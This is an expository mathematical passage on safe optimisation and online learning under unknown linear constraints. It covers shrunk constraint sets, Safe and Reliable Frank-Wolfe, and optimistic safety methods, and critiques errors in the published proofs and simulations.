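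The factor √d can occur, however. In a cube with d settings, each between 0 and 1, the corners move inward by √d·τ. With 20 settings and τ = 0.1, they move 0.45, and the shrunk cube keeps only about 1.2% of the original volume.

### Sets with curved sides

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, extend the idea to sets without flat sides. They shrink a set by keeping only the points around which a ball of radius Δ fits inside the set, an operation called Minkowski subtraction. For a polytope with unit-norm rows and a Euclidean ball, this gives D_τ with τ = Δ. They define the sharpness of a set as the largest distance from any of its points to the shrunk set.

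For polytopes, their bound on sharpness also grows in proportion to the shrinkage and covers every set of independent rows. It uses the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and is looser for the 20-degree tip (8.0Δ instead of 5.8Δ). They also prove that sharpness grows at most in proportion to Δ for every closed and bounded convex set with a non-empty interior, and for some non-convex sets. This result holds whenever each point of the set belongs to a polytope that has a non-empty interior and lies inside the set.

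A cusp does not meet this condition. For example, the region where x is between 0 and 1 and |y| ≤ x² narrows to a point at the origin. A ball of radius 0.01 fits no closer than about 0.10 from the tip, and a ball of radius 0.0001 no closer than about 0.01. A learner whose uncertainty falls by a factor of 100 therefore gets only ten times closer to an optimum at the tip. Hutchinson and colleagues also ran a learning algorithm on three polytopes with different condition numbers and found that sharpness affected its regret, though they averaged only six runs for each.

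### The loss from a fixed margin

Suppose that the objective f changes by at most M per unit of distance. If x* is the best point of D, some point of D_τ lies within α_D·τ of it, so

min over D_τ of f − min over D of f ≤ M·α_D·τ.

In the square with τ = 0.1, the maximum of x + y falls from 2 to 1.8. The slope of x + y is √2 and the corner moves by 0.1√2 ≈ 0.141, so the bound on the loss is √2 × 0.1√2 = 0.2. The bound is again exact because x + y increases fastest in the direction from the new corner to the old one.

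For most objectives, the loss is smaller than the general bound allows. Usmanova and colleagues tested their algorithm on a cube with every setting between −1 and 1, minimising half the squared distance to the point (2, 0.5, …, 0.5). The best safe point is (1, 0.5, …, 0.5), which is on one face of the cube, away from its edges. Tightening the limits by 0.01 raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.51, whatever the number of settings. With 20 settings, the general bound allows a loss of 0.32, because it combines the steepest slope anywhere in the cube with the distance to a corner. If the optimum has a slack of more than τ in every limit, there is no loss.

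### Tightening as an instruction

A designer may tell the algorithm to obey tightened limits, as Usmanova and colleagues suggest for keeping their measurement points inside D. If those points lie a distance ω from the current choice, it is enough to tighten limit i by

τ_i ≥ L_i·ω,

where L_i is an upper bound on ‖a_i‖. A step of length ω raises a_i·x by at most ‖a_i‖·ω, so a choice that meets the tightened limit cannot produce a measurement point beyond the real one. The learner need not know a_i, only a cap on its length. In practice it adds τ_i to every reading of a_i·x − b_i. (The formula in the paper subtracts the amount, which would loosen the limit.)

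With ω = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the loss in the cube example is 0.01. More data would not reduce this loss. A shorter step would, but readings taken closer together give a less precise estimate of a limit's slope, so the learner would need more of them.

The practice of tightening limits predates safe learning. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski developed robust optimisation in papers from 1998 to 2000. In this approach, the user defines an uncertainty set of possible values for the unknown numbers and accepts only decisions that satisfy the constraints for every value in the set. If only the thresholds b_i are uncertain, by up to τ in either direction, the acceptable decisions are exactly D_τ. If a row a_i may be off by a vector of length up to r, the limit tightens by r·‖x‖, which depends on the decision. If the possible rows and thresholds form an ellipsoid, the limit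 tightens by the margin β·s(x).

Usmanova and colleagues base their safety analysis on this work, but note that classical robust optimisation fixes the uncertainty set before optimisation starts, whereas a safe learner collects information as it goes and can narrow its margin. Controllers that plan ahead use another version, tightening their limits along predicted trajectories.

### Shrinkage as a step in a proof

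The shrunk set can also be useful when no algorithm computes it. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) studies a learner whose objective changes from round to round and whose algorithm works inside a certified safe set. The paper uses the shrunk set to bound how far the certified set can be from the best safe choice.

Let h be the largest margin β·s(x) in D, and suppose that the confidence ellipsoids contain the true limits. A point with a true slack of 2h has an estimated slack of at least h, which is enough to certify it. With τ = 2h, the certified safe set therefore contains D_τ and lies inside D. The best safe choice is then no farther from the certified safe set than from D_τ, a distance of at most α_D·2h. The learner cannot compute D_τ because it does not know A, but the argument only requires that D_τ exists.

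The earlier example with the limit x ≤ 1 shows how cautious this is. Suppose the settings run from −1 to 1. With 100 readings at ±0.2 and β = 3, the largest margin is 0.153, so τ = 0.306 and the shrunk set ends at 0.694. The certified limit was 0.867 when the fitted line equalled the truth and 0.797 when its slope was too steep. The shrunk set underestimates what the learner can use in both cases, but its flat sides make the loss easy to bound, and the bound falls as readings accumulate. Fereydounian and colleagues use D_τ only in their analysis, to help prove that their algorithm stays safe.

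### When τ is too large

The unit square shrinks to its midpoint at τ = 0.5, and for any larger τ the set is empty. Hutchinson and colleagues call this threshold the maximum shrinkage. For a polytope with unit rows, it is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside. The triangle with the 20-degree tip disappears at τ = 0.146, although it is almost as long as the square. Once D_τ is empty, the bound on the loss no longer applies.

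Tightening often excludes the safe seed much earlier. A seed at (0.95, 0.5) in the unit square has a slack of 0.05, so tightening with τ = 0.1 excludes it, although the shrunk square keeps 64% of the original area. An algorithm that has to obey the tightened limits then has no first trial known to be allowed, even though the seed is safe. A designer who tightens to protect measurement points must therefore choose the step ω small enough that L_i·ω does not exceed the seed's slack in any limit.

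In a proof, a seed near the boundary instead increases the amount of data the theorem requires. Chaudhary and Kalathil let their learner explore around the seed until τ falls below the seed's slack, which ensures that D_τ contains the seed and so isn't empty. A smaller slack requires more exploration because τ has to fall further and because the exploratory steps, whose size is proportional to the slack, carry less information. In their formula, the required number of exploratory rounds grows like one over the fourth power of the slack, so a seed with half the slack needs 16 times as many rounds, all else being equal.

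## How Reliable Frank-Wolfe stays inside unknown limits

Fereydounian and colleagues use the shrunk set to analyse Reliable Frank-Wolfe, an algorithm that improves an objective while learning linear limits from noisy readings. It is based on a method for known limits that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956.

### An ordinary Frank-Wolfe step

Suppose first that the learner knows the polytope D. At the current point x_t, it computes the gradient ∇f(x_t), which lists the slope of the objective in each setting. It then finds the point of D that would be best if the objective kept these slopes everywhere:

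v_t = the v in D with the lowest value of ∇f(x_t)·v.

A linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner, so standard linear programming software can find v_t. The learner moves part of the way towards this target:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η_t·(v_t − x_t).

From here on, η_t is the step size, a number between 0 and 1, and no longer a measurement error. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the convex set D, so it is in D too.

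In the two-setting version of Usmanova and colleagues' test problem, both settings lie between −1 and 1, and the objective is half the squared distance to (2, 0.5). At (0, 0) the gradient is (−2, −0.5), so the target is the corner (1, 1). Moving halfway there leads to (0.5, 0.5) and lowers the objective from 2.125 to 1.125. The lowest safe value is 0.5, at (1, 0.5).

The same calculation gives a measure of how much is left to gain, the Frank-Wolfe gap:

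gap(x) = the largest value of ∇f(x)·(x − v) over all v in D.

At (0, 0) the gap is 2.5. If f is convex, the gap is never smaller than the difference between the current value of f and the best achievable value. That difference is 1.625 here. The learner can therefore stop once the gap is below the required accuracy ε. If f is not convex, a gap of zero means only that no small move within D improves f to first order. The point may be a saddle point or a local minimum far worse than the best one.

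### Safe Frank-Wolfe

Usmanova and colleagues adapted this method to unknown limits. Their algorithm, Safe Frank-Wolfe, takes measurements around the current point, fits every limit by least squares and picks a corner of the fitted polytope as its target. It leaves no margin at this stage, and a fit can place a limit too far out as easily as too far in, so the target often lies outside the true safe set. But the learner moves only 1/(t+2) of the way to the target, which is half in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third.

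The slack in a linear limit averages in the same way as the points do:

new slack = (1 − η_t)·(old slack) + η_t·(slack at the target).

If the target lies exactly on a true limit, its slack is zero, so a step of size η_t towards it leaves the learner with a fraction 1 − η_t of its old slack. After t rounds of moving towards the same limit with steps of 1/(t+2), the learner has ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(t+1) of the slack it had at the safe seed. If the target is slightly outside the limit, slightly less slack remains.

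To certify the new point, the learner needs a margin smaller than the remaining slack. The margin falls like 1/√N, where N is the total number of readings, so N has to grow roughly like t², where t is the number of rounds. In the theorem of Usmanova and colleagues, N is C·t²·(ln t)², and the logarithms allow for accumulated fitting errors. For their experiments they calculated C as 24d², where d is the number of settings, so ten settings and 15 rounds require about four million readings.

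The learner also needs a stopping rule. It cannot compute the true gap because D is unknown, so it computes the gap for the fitted polytope, adds a bound on the error and stops when the sum is below ε.

### Reliable Frank-Wolfe, line by line

Reliable Frank-Wolfe starts from a safe seed x_0. Each round has five operations:

1. Take n_t readings around x_t, split evenly over the same 2d measuring points as before, with steps of length r₀.
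2. Fit all the limits by least squares to every reading so far. The fitted limits form the polytope D̂_t.
3. Update an estimate g_t of the gradient.
4. Find the corner v̂_t of D̂_t with the lowest value of g_t·v.
5. Move to x_{t+1} = x_t + η_t·(v̂_t − x_t).

After T rounds, the algorithm returns one of the points it has visited, chosen at random. This is because the guarantee for non-convex objectives covers the average gap over all rounds, and any single round, including the last, could be a bad one. (The theorems for convex objectives cover the last point.)

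The first two operations and the last two come from Safe Frank-Wolfe. The third uses STORM, a method that Cutkosky and Orabona introduced in 2019. Let G_t(x) be a noisy gradient at x calculated from the random sample of round t. The update is

g_t = G_t(x_t) + (1 − ρ_t)·( g_{t−1} − G_t(x_{t−1}) ),

where ρ_t is between 0 and 1. The algorithm evaluates the same sample at the new point and the old one, so that most of the sampling error cancels. For example, suppose the true slope was 5 at the old point, where the estimate was 5.3, and is 4.8 at the new point. The new sample reads 2 too high at both, so it gives 7 and 6.8. With ρ_t = 0.1, the estimate is 6.8 + 0.9 × (5.3 − 7) = 5.27. The error is 0.47, compared with 2 for the new reading alone.

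This works when the learner can reuse a sample, such as a batch of data or a simulated disturbance. But an engineer cannot test two settings of a real reactor under identical random disturbances.

None of the five operations uses the shrunk set D_τ or the certified safe set. The target in the fourth operation may be unsafe, as in Safe Frank-Wolfe, and the algorithm does not check the next point before moving to it. The algorithm's safety depends on whether the theorems prescribe enough readings for the chosen step sizes. One variant of Safe Frank-Wolfe is more cautious because it measures until it can certify the next point.

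### Why non-convex objectives need larger steps

Let L be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, and Λ the diameter of D. Apart from errors in the gradient and the limits, each round satisfies

gap(x_t) ≤ ( f(x_t) − f(x_{t+1}) )/η_t + ½·L·Λ²·η_t.

The first term on the right is the improvement in this round divided by the step size. The second accounts for the curvature of f. The total improvement over a run cannot exceed the initial distance from the best value, so the average of the first term over T rounds is at most about that distance divided by T·η_T. With steps of 1/√t, the averages of both terms fall like 1/√T, so reaching an average gap of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. With steps of 1/t, T·η_T stays near 1, so the bound on the first term does not improve as T grows.

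Fereydounian and colleagues therefore use a step size of η_t = (t+2)^(−1/2) for non-convex objectives with exact gradients. With noisy gradients they use (t+2)^(−2/3), which lets the STORM error fall like t^(−1/3) and leads to about 1/ε³ rounds. Both step sizes are much larger than those of Safe Frank-Wolfe. Larger steps use up slack faster, so they introduced geometric shrinkage to show that the learner still has enough slack left.

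### The published safety argument

The argument relies on a lower bound on the slack at the target. Let p be the point of D_τ nearest to v̂_t. By definition, p has a slack of at least τ in every limit. If a_max is the length of the longest row a_i, the slack falls by at most a_max·‖v̂_t − p‖ from p to v̂_t.

That distance has two parts. The target is a corner of the fitted polytope, which lies within C₁/√N_t of D for some constant C₁ if the confidence ellipsoids contain the true limits. And no point of D is farther than α_D·τ from D_τ. Together these give

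slack at the target ≥ τ·(1 − α_D·a_max) − e_t, where e_t = a_max·C₁/√N_t.

Fereydounian and colleagues then rescale the limits so that α_D·a_max equals one half, and they obtain

new slack ≥ (1 − η_t)·(old slack) + η_t·τ/2 − η_t·e_t.

If there are enough readings to keep e_t below τ/4, every step adds at least η_t·τ/4 of slack. With η_t = (t+2)^(−2/3), the slack in round t is then at least τ/(4(t+1)^(2/3)). Half of this covers the difference between true and estimated slack. The margin is at most a constant divided by √N_t, so if N_t grows like t^(4/3), the margin falls at the same rate as the slack bound, t^(−2/3). Round t therefore takes a constant times (t+1)^(1/3) readings. With about 1/ε³ rounds, the total number of readings grows like (1/ε³)^(4/3) = 1/ε⁴.

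### An error in the rescaling

This argument has a mistake in the June 2020 version of the paper. Fereydounian and colleagues calculate α_D from the original limits but apply the distance bound to the rescaled ones, for which α_D has a different value. No rescaling can make α_D·a_max equal one half. Dividing every limit by 10 divides both a_max and ρ_min(D) by 10. This multiplies α_D = √d/ρ_min(D) by 10, so the product stays the same. The product is also at least √d, because ρ_min(D) cannot exceed the length of the longest row.

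The factor 1 − α_D·a_max is therefore never positive. For the unit square it is −0.41, and for the triangle with the 20-degree tip it is −4.76. A positive τ can then only weaken the bound, so the best choice is τ = 0, which leaves

new slack ≥ (1 − η_t)·(old slack) − η_t·e_t.

This is the same bound that Safe Frank-Wolfe relies on. Shrinkage has added nothing to it.

A case with one setting confirms this. Suppose the limits are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, known exactly, and the objective is −x. The target is always x = 1, which has no slack, so each step multiplies the slack by exactly (1 − η_t). If the published inequality held, a learner that had exact readings and started with more than τ/2 of slack could never have less than τ/2. It could then never approach an optimum that lies on a limit, which contradicts the paper's convergence theorems.

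Usmanova and colleagues had already remarked that the slack can fall as fast as the product of the factors 1 − η_t, for instance when the algorithm keeps moving towards the same limit, and that larger steps therefore need more readings. The product behaves very differently for the step sizes in question:

| Step size | Slack left after 10 steps | Slack left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t+2) | 9.1% | 0.99% |
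| (t+2)^(−2/3) | 1.4% | 0.0007% |
| (t+2)^(−1/2) | 0.26% | 0.0000001% |
| 2/(t+2) | 0 | 0 |

With steps of (t+2)^(−2/3), the remaining slack falls roughly like exp(−3·t^(1/3)), faster than any power of t. To certify the point after 100 steps, the learner would need about two million times as many readings as with steps of 1/(t+2). The published schedule prescribes far fewer. Suppose the fitting error starts at 1% of the seed's slack and falls like t^(−2/3), as in that schedule. After 30 steps towards the same limit, the error is 0.10% of the seed's slack, but only 0.08% of that slack is left. From then on, the learner's position depends mainly on errors in recent fits. If those errors are symmetric, a setting next to a single limit is about as likely to be outside it as inside.

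Such violations would be small and keep shrinking, because the fitted limits approach the true ones. They may be acceptable in some applications. But the theorem states that every visited point is safe with probability 1 − δ, and the published proof does not establish this for non-convex objectives.

The step size 2/(t+2), which the paper uses for convex objectives with exact gradients, equals 1 in the first round, so the learner jumps all the way to the first fitted corner. With d settings, that corner lies on d fitted limits, and it is safe only if each of them is at least as strict there as the true limit. If the errors are small, symmetric and independent, the probability that the corner is safe is about 1 in 2^d, or about one in a million with 20 settings.

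There are ways to repair the algorithm. For convex objectives, steps of 1/(t+2) work with both exact and noisy gradients, because the argument for Safe Frank-Wolfe then applies, at the cost of some logarithms. For non-convex objectives, the learner could pick its target from the fitted polytope with every limit tightened by τ. The target would then have a true slack of at least τ minus the fitting error, and every step would restore some slack:

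new slack ≥ (1 − η_t)·(old slack) + η_t·(τ − fitting error).

That algorithm would optimise over a shrunk set, which Reliable Frank-Wolfe does not do, and would lose up to M·α_D·τ by staying away from the limits. The mistake does not affect Chaudhary and Kalathil's argument, which relies only on the distance bound with α_D, and that bound is sound.

### The rates

These are the published complexities of reaching accuracy ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For convex objectives, ε is how far the objective is from its best value, and for non-convex ones it is the average Frank-Wolfe gap.

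| Objective | Gradients | Algorithm | Gradient calls | Readings on the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | exact | Safe Frank-Wolfe | 1/ε | d³/ε² |
| Convex | exact | Reliable Frank-Wolfe | 1/ε | d²/ε² |
| Convex | noisy | Safe Frank-Wolfe | 1/ε³ | d³/ε² |
| Convex | noisy | Reliable Frank-Wolfe | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ |
| Non-convex | exact | Reliable Frank-Wolfe | 1/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Non-convex | noisy | Reliable Frank-Wolfe | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ |

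According to Fereydounian and colleagues, the numbers of gradient calls for non-convex objectives match the best known results for problems with known limits. The convergence analysis behind these numbers does not use the faulty inequality, but it assumes that every visited point is in D.

The reduction from d³ to d² depends on the rescaling. Fereydounian and colleagues divide the noise by a factor containing √d, which removes one power of d from the number of readings. But the rescaling also divides the limits by that factor, so the readings are no more precise relative to what they measure. Correcting for this returns the count for convex objectives to d³, the same as for Safe Frank-Wolfe.

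For convex objectives with noisy gradients, Reliable Frank-Wolfe uses fewer gradient samples than Safe Frank-Wolfe but more readings on the limits. Safe Frank-Wolfe takes about 1/ε steps and averages around t² gradient samples in round t. Reliable Frank-Wolfe evaluates only two noisy gradients per round but needs about 1/ε² rounds, and its total number of readings on the limits grows with the square of the number of rounds. With d = 10 settings and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, switching from Safe to Reliable Frank-Wolfe cuts gradient calls from a million to 10,000. It also raises the number of readings on the limits from ten million to ten billion, or to a hundred billion with the corrected power of d.

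This is worthwhile if gradients are hard to obtain and readings of the limits take almost no effort, for instance when the objective comes from a slow simulation and the limits from a quick sensor. In the reactor, each batch gives a reading of the objective and every limit together, so an extra reading of the limits requires another batch. Safe Frank-Wolfe would be the better choice there.

Fereydounian and colleagues also compare their counts with those of a log-barrier method, which stays away from the limits by adding a penalty that grows without bound near them. That method needs about d³/ε⁷ function values. However, it handles curved limits, works without gradients and uses a different optimality criterion, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is more efficient on the same task.

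### What the guarantee leaves out

Even with a correct proof, the guarantee would cover only the points x_t. The algorithm takes all its readings of the limits at a distance r₀ from these points, and the theorems allow the measuring points to lie up to r₀ outside the true safe set. In the reactor example with measuring points half a unit away, a learner at 90 °C would run a batch at 91 °C to take a reading. In the example with ten settings, the guarantee would cover 10,000 points and leave out ten billion readings.

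The learner can avoid this by tightening the limits, or lessen it by reducing r₀. When r₀ is small, the sample size in the theorems grows like 1/r₀², so halving r₀ quadruples the sample size.

The limits must also be linear. If a limit is curved, more readings at the same points would only shrink the confidence ellipsoid around the wrong line, because the ellipsoid contains only linear limits.

Choosing n_t is also difficult. Its formula depends on the size of D, the longest row, ρ_min(D) and τ, which has to be small enough that D_τ is not empty. These all describe the polytope that the learner is trying to discover. An engineer could insert cautious guesses, but the sample size grows like 1/τ², so a guess for τ that is ten times too low requires a hundred times as many readings. The formula also uses the large confidence multiplier from 2008. Because the sample size grows with the square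 of the multiplier, using the newer one would cut the sample size by a factor of about 200 in the earlier example with one setting.

The appendix also contains a smaller slip. To compare the estimated slack at x with the true slack, Fereydounian and colleagues multiply the error in the fitted coefficients by the length of the vector (x, −1), which is √(1 + ‖x‖²). They then drop this factor, which is at least 1 and can be as large as √(1 + Γ²), where Γ is the greatest distance from the origin to any point of D. Restoring it does not change the rates. It raises the prescribed number of readings at most fourfold, because another term in the formula already contains (1 + Γ)².

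### The cutting-machine simulation

Fereydounian and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated cutting machine with two settings. The first, x, ranges from 100 to 200 and the second, y, from 0.08 to 0.16. The objective is

(22/xy)·(50 + 40/h₁),

where h₁ is a quadratic function of both settings. The machine must also satisfy

0.0844 − 0.010035x + 7.0877y ≤ 0.

They ran two log-barrier methods as baselines, one designed for exact function values and one for noisy values. To make the comparison fair, they gave Reliable Frank-Wolfe the same gradient estimator as the baseline and did not count the function calls used to estimate gradients.

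Two graphs plot the objective, one against the number of readings on the limits and the other against the number of calls to the objective. Both runs start at (150, 0.09) with a noise level of 0.01. A third graph shows the algorithm's path from (130, 0.09) with a noise level of 0.06, along with the true safe set and successive estimates of it. Fereydounian and colleagues present this graph to illustrate safety and convergence. They also report that the objective oscillates after reaching a local optimum, which they attribute to the random gradient and the random fitted set. One would expect this of an algorithm that follows the corners of a fluctuating polytope.

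The simulation is a weak test of safety. A plotted path shows only one run, but testing a claim about a failure probability of δ requires many runs and a count of violations, which Fereydounian and colleagues do not report. They also do not compare the algorithm with Safe Frank-Wolfe, the closest alternative. Reliable Frank-Wolfe has an advantage over the log-barrier methods from the start, because those methods do not use the fact that the limits are linear.

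The problem is also easier than it appears. With the formulas as printed, the objective is lowest at the corner (200, 0.16), where it is about 36, compared with 84 at the first starting point. The sloping limit has a slack of 0.79 at that corner, so it does not affect the optimum. Only the upper ends of the two ranges determine it, and an operator would normally know those.

The measurement radius is 0.01 for both settings, which on this machine is too large for y and too small for x. It is an eighth of y's range, so at the optimum the algorithm takes readings at y = 0.17, well outside the true safe set. It is a ten-thousandth of x's range, and moving x by 0.01 changes the sloping limit by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the lower noise level. Rescaling the two settings to a common range before the run would avoid both problems.

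The sample-size formula has no practical use here. If all five limits are treated as unknown, τ can be at most 0.04, and the formula for noisy gradients then requires more than 60 trillion readings in the first round alone, even with a confidence multiplier of 1. Measuring both settings from the middle of their ranges lowers this to about 260 billion, though it changes nothing about the machine. The plotted runs must have used far fewer readings, so they do not test the theorem's schedule.

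## The price of caution when decisions repeat

Reliable Frank-Wolfe and Safe Frank-Wolfe search for one good setting. Their theorems do not penalise the poor settings that the learner tries along the way, but regret counts all of them.

Online convex optimisation is a standard model of repeated decisions. In each round the learner picks a point x_t, and an adversary picks a convex loss function f_t, which need not resemble earlier ones. The learner then sees f_t and incurs the loss f_t(x_t). In the safe version, the learner's choices must also satisfy fixed linear constraints Ax ≤ b. The learner knows b but not A, and gets one noisy measurement of Ax_t per round. For example, Chaudhary and Kalathil simulate a data centre with servers in five zones of New York, where a scheduler decides every hour how hard to run each zone as electricity prices change.

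In a safe linear bandit, the objective is a fixed linear function, which makes the problem easier, but the learner observes only a noisy measurement of the function's value at the chosen point.

### Explore first, then optimise

Chaudhary and Kalathil divide the T rounds into two phases. For the first T₀ rounds, the learner makes random choices near the safe seed x₀:

x_t = (1 − r)·x₀ + r·ζ_t.

Here ζ_t is a random vector with mean zero and length at most 1, and r is the seed's slack divided by S, an upper limit on the length of the rows of A. The learner then fits A once, computes the certified safe set and stays inside it for the remaining rounds. After each round it takes a step that would have lowered the latest cost. If the step leaves the certified set, the learner moves to the nearest point in the set, which is called projection.

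The exploration formula can be unsafe unless the engineer measures all settings from the seed, so that x₀ = 0. The factor 1 − r pulls the choices towards the origin, which may lie outside the true safe set. If the safe settings run from 1 to 2, the seed is 1.5 and S = 1, then r = 0.5 and the choices scatter around 0.75, which is below the safe range. The formula x₀ + r·ζ_t avoids this because a step of length r uses at most r·S of slack, and the seed has that much.

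An example with one setting illustrates how long to explore. The cost is −x, the seed is 0 and the true limit is x ≤ 1. The learner knows the threshold of 1 but not the slope. The noise is σ = 0.1, the multiplier is β = 3, and the exploratory choices are −0.5 and 0.5 with equal probability. Each exploratory round costs 1 on average. After T₀ of them, the margin is about 0.6/√T₀, and the learner loses roughly that much in every later round. Over a million rounds, if the fitted slope is right, the losses are:

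| Exploratory rounds | Loss while exploring | Loss from the margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 18,600 | 19,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,900 | 15,900 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,700 | 101,700 |

In general, the two losses grow like T₀ and T/√T₀. They balance when T₀ is about T^(2/3), which makes both of order T^(2/3). The gradient steps add a smaller loss, of order √T.

The regret also depends on the number of settings, d. In the proof, the distance bound from the shrunk set contributes √d through α_D and another √d through β, which gives the d·T^(2/3) rate that later papers quote. But exploration adds a further √d, because a random vector of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/d in each direction, so each reading carries less information about each weight as d grows. The theorem's regret bound, as stated, therefore grows like d^1.5·T^(2/3). Exploring for d·T^(2/3) rounds would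 restore the quoted rate.

In the theorem, halving the seed's slack multiplies the required exploration, T₀, by 16. Because T₀ is T^(2/3), the run must be 64 times as long.

Chaudhary and Kalathil tested the method on a square safe set for a million rounds, 10,000 of them exploratory. Averaged over six runs, the regret after t rounds, divided by t^(2/3), settled near 20 for linear costs and near 4 for quadratic ones. Total regret was therefore about 200,000 and 40,000, respectively, or 0.2 and 0.04 per round. In the data-centre simulation, the scheduler broke no limit in 10,000 hours.

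The levelling-off cannot confirm the rate, contrary to their interpretation, because all the runs have the same length. The certified set stops changing after exploration, so a learner whose optimum lies on a limit loses about the same amount in every later round. If the run continued with the same set, regret would eventually grow in proportion to t. Testing the rate would require separate runs with different values of T, each with its own exploration phase.

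### Choosing optimistically and scaling back

In that simulation, the learner does not use its last 990,000 readings of the limits. Refitting after every round would use them but would not be enough, because a learner that always makes the best certified choice may never take the readings needed to certify a better one.

Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, solve this problem with two sets. They place the seed at the origin and fit A by least squares with a small penalty, as before. The margin is again β·s(x), and because the thresholds are known, it is zero at the seed and grows in proportion to the distance along any direction. The sets are:

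pessimistic set: all x with â_i·x + β·s(x) ≤ b_i for every limit i

optimistic set: all x with â_i·x − β·s(x) ≤ b_i for every limit i

The pessimistic set is the certified safe set. The optimistic set contains every choice that would be safe if each limit were as lenient as the data allow. When the confidence bounds hold, the true safe set contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic set.

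Optimistically Safe OCO (OSOCO) uses an ordinary online algorithm to choose a point in the optimistic set, then scales this point back towards the seed until it reaches the pessimistic set. Suppose a direction is possibly safe up to 1.2 and certified safe up to 0.9. If the online algorithm picks 1.2, the learner multiplies this by 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and plays 0.9.

The regret has two parts. One is the regret that the optimistic choices would have had. Since the optimistic set contains the true safe set, an algorithm that competes with the best point of the former also competes with the best safe choice. The other part, the cost of safety, comes from scaling back. If x is the point the learner plays and b_min is the seed's smallest slack, then

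1 − scaling factor ≤ 2β·s(x)/b_min.

In the example with a threshold of 1, the margin at 0.9 is 0.125, so the bound is 0.25, which equals the fraction lost. The learner loses much only when it plays a point with a large margin, and a reading there also reduces the uncertainty most. After t readings in one direction, the margin there is of order 1/√t, and these margins add up to about 2√T over T rounds. With d directions to learn and a multiplier β that grows like √d, the total is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, OSOCO achieves this regret without violating any constraint.

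In the earlier one-setting example, with β still fixed at 3, the method would lose about 720 in a million rounds, compared with 15,900 for the best row of the table. The general rates differ less. Ignoring constants, they differ by a factor of ten at T = 1,000,000, where T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

### Why the learner scales instead of projecting

Instead of scaling the optimistic choice, OSOCO could move from it to the nearest certified point, as Chaudhary and Kalathil's learner does after a gradient step. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer scaling because it keeps the direction of the optimistic choice, so the learner gets information about that direction.

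Suppose the limit is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 1, and the learner knows from many readings that a₁ = 1 but only that a₂ is between −1 and 1. A point is certified if x₁ + |x₂| ≤ 1 and possibly safe if x₁ − |x₂| ≤ 1. Suppose also that the online algorithm keeps making the optimistic choice (1.5, 0.5), which is safe only if a₂ = −1. A learner that projects will keep playing the nearest certified point, (1, 0). Readings there depend only on a₁, so it never learns anything about a₂. A learner that scales will start at (0.75, 0.25), where each reading includes 0.25a₂. As it narrows the range of a₂, it either certifies points closer to (1.5, 0.5) or rules that point out.

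The proof also depends on scaling. The played point is a multiple of the chosen point, so large uncertainty at the chosen point implies large uncertainty at the played point.

### Restarts and computing time

Most online algorithms assume a fixed set of choices, but the optimistic set changes as data arrive. If the learner restarted the online algorithm after every round, it could not learn from past costs. OSOCO therefore updates both sets and restarts the algorithm only when the determinant of the matrix V, which measures how much information the readings contain, has doubled. This happens at most about 4d·ln T times, or 110 times for d = 2 settings and T = 1 million rounds. Because regret between restarts grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the restarts raise the optimistic part of the regret by a factor of at most √110, about 10.

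The optimistic set may also not be convex. In the example above, (2, 1) and (2, −1) are both possibly safe, but their midpoint (2, 0) is not. Ordinary gradient descent does not work on such a set. Hutchinson and colleagues first use an algorithm that covers the set with a grid and shifts probability towards grid points with low past costs. In their two-setting simulation, the formula for a phase of a million rounds allows a grid of almost seven billion points. They therefore offer a faster version, which slightly enlarges the optimistic set so that it consists of 2d convex pieces. It runs gradient descent in each piece and picks a piece at random, with probabilities based on past costs. This change raises the regret to order d^1.5·√T.

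### Safety on average and random limits

A second version of OSOCO guarantees that the expected value of Ax_t stays within the limits in every round. The high-probability guarantee alone does not ensure this, because the confidence bounds may fail, and violations then raise the average. Hutchinson and colleagues compensate by tightening every limit by κ = b_min/T and making the failure probability correspondingly small.

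Here the algorithm does work with a shrunk set, and the resulting loss is easy to bound. If x* is the best safe choice, scaling it towards the seed by the factor 1 − κ/b_min gives a point that satisfies all the tightened limits. This point is κ/b_min times the length of x* away from x*, so the total loss from tightening is at most a constant over the whole run. This argument does not need α_D and can give a much sharper bound than one that uses it. For the unit square with a seed at its centre, it gives the exact corner distance of 1.41τ. If one side tilts by a degree, it gives about 1.44τ, whereas the bound with α_D rises to 115τ.

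The same version handles limits drawn anew each round from a fixed distribution. The learner treats each limit's deviation from the average as measurement noise. It must know a choice that is strictly safe on average, and the average value of the constraint for that choice. Its choices then satisfy the constraint in expectation in every round, but may still violate it for a particular draw.

### What the simulations found

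Hutchinson and colleagues compared the faster version of OSOCO with other methods, running 30 trials of each on a problem with two settings, x₁ and x₂, quadratic costs whose centre moved randomly, and the limit −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8. A 2017 method that allows violations but puts a growing penalty on them had the lowest regret, but its violations were considerable. Cutting one of its parameters to 1% of the usual value nearly eliminated the violations but made the regret large. OSOCO had the second-lowest regret, followed by Chaudhary and Kalathil's method, and never broke the fixed limit.

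The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the constants of the simulation, the first term of the bound for the original version is about 3.8 per round after a million rounds. A learner that never left the seed would lose only about 1.4 per round, and the bound takes about eight million rounds to fall below that. Nearly all of β here comes from the penalty in the least-squares fit rather than noise. A smaller penalty might therefore tighten the bound, but the proof requires this one.

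### Safe linear bandits

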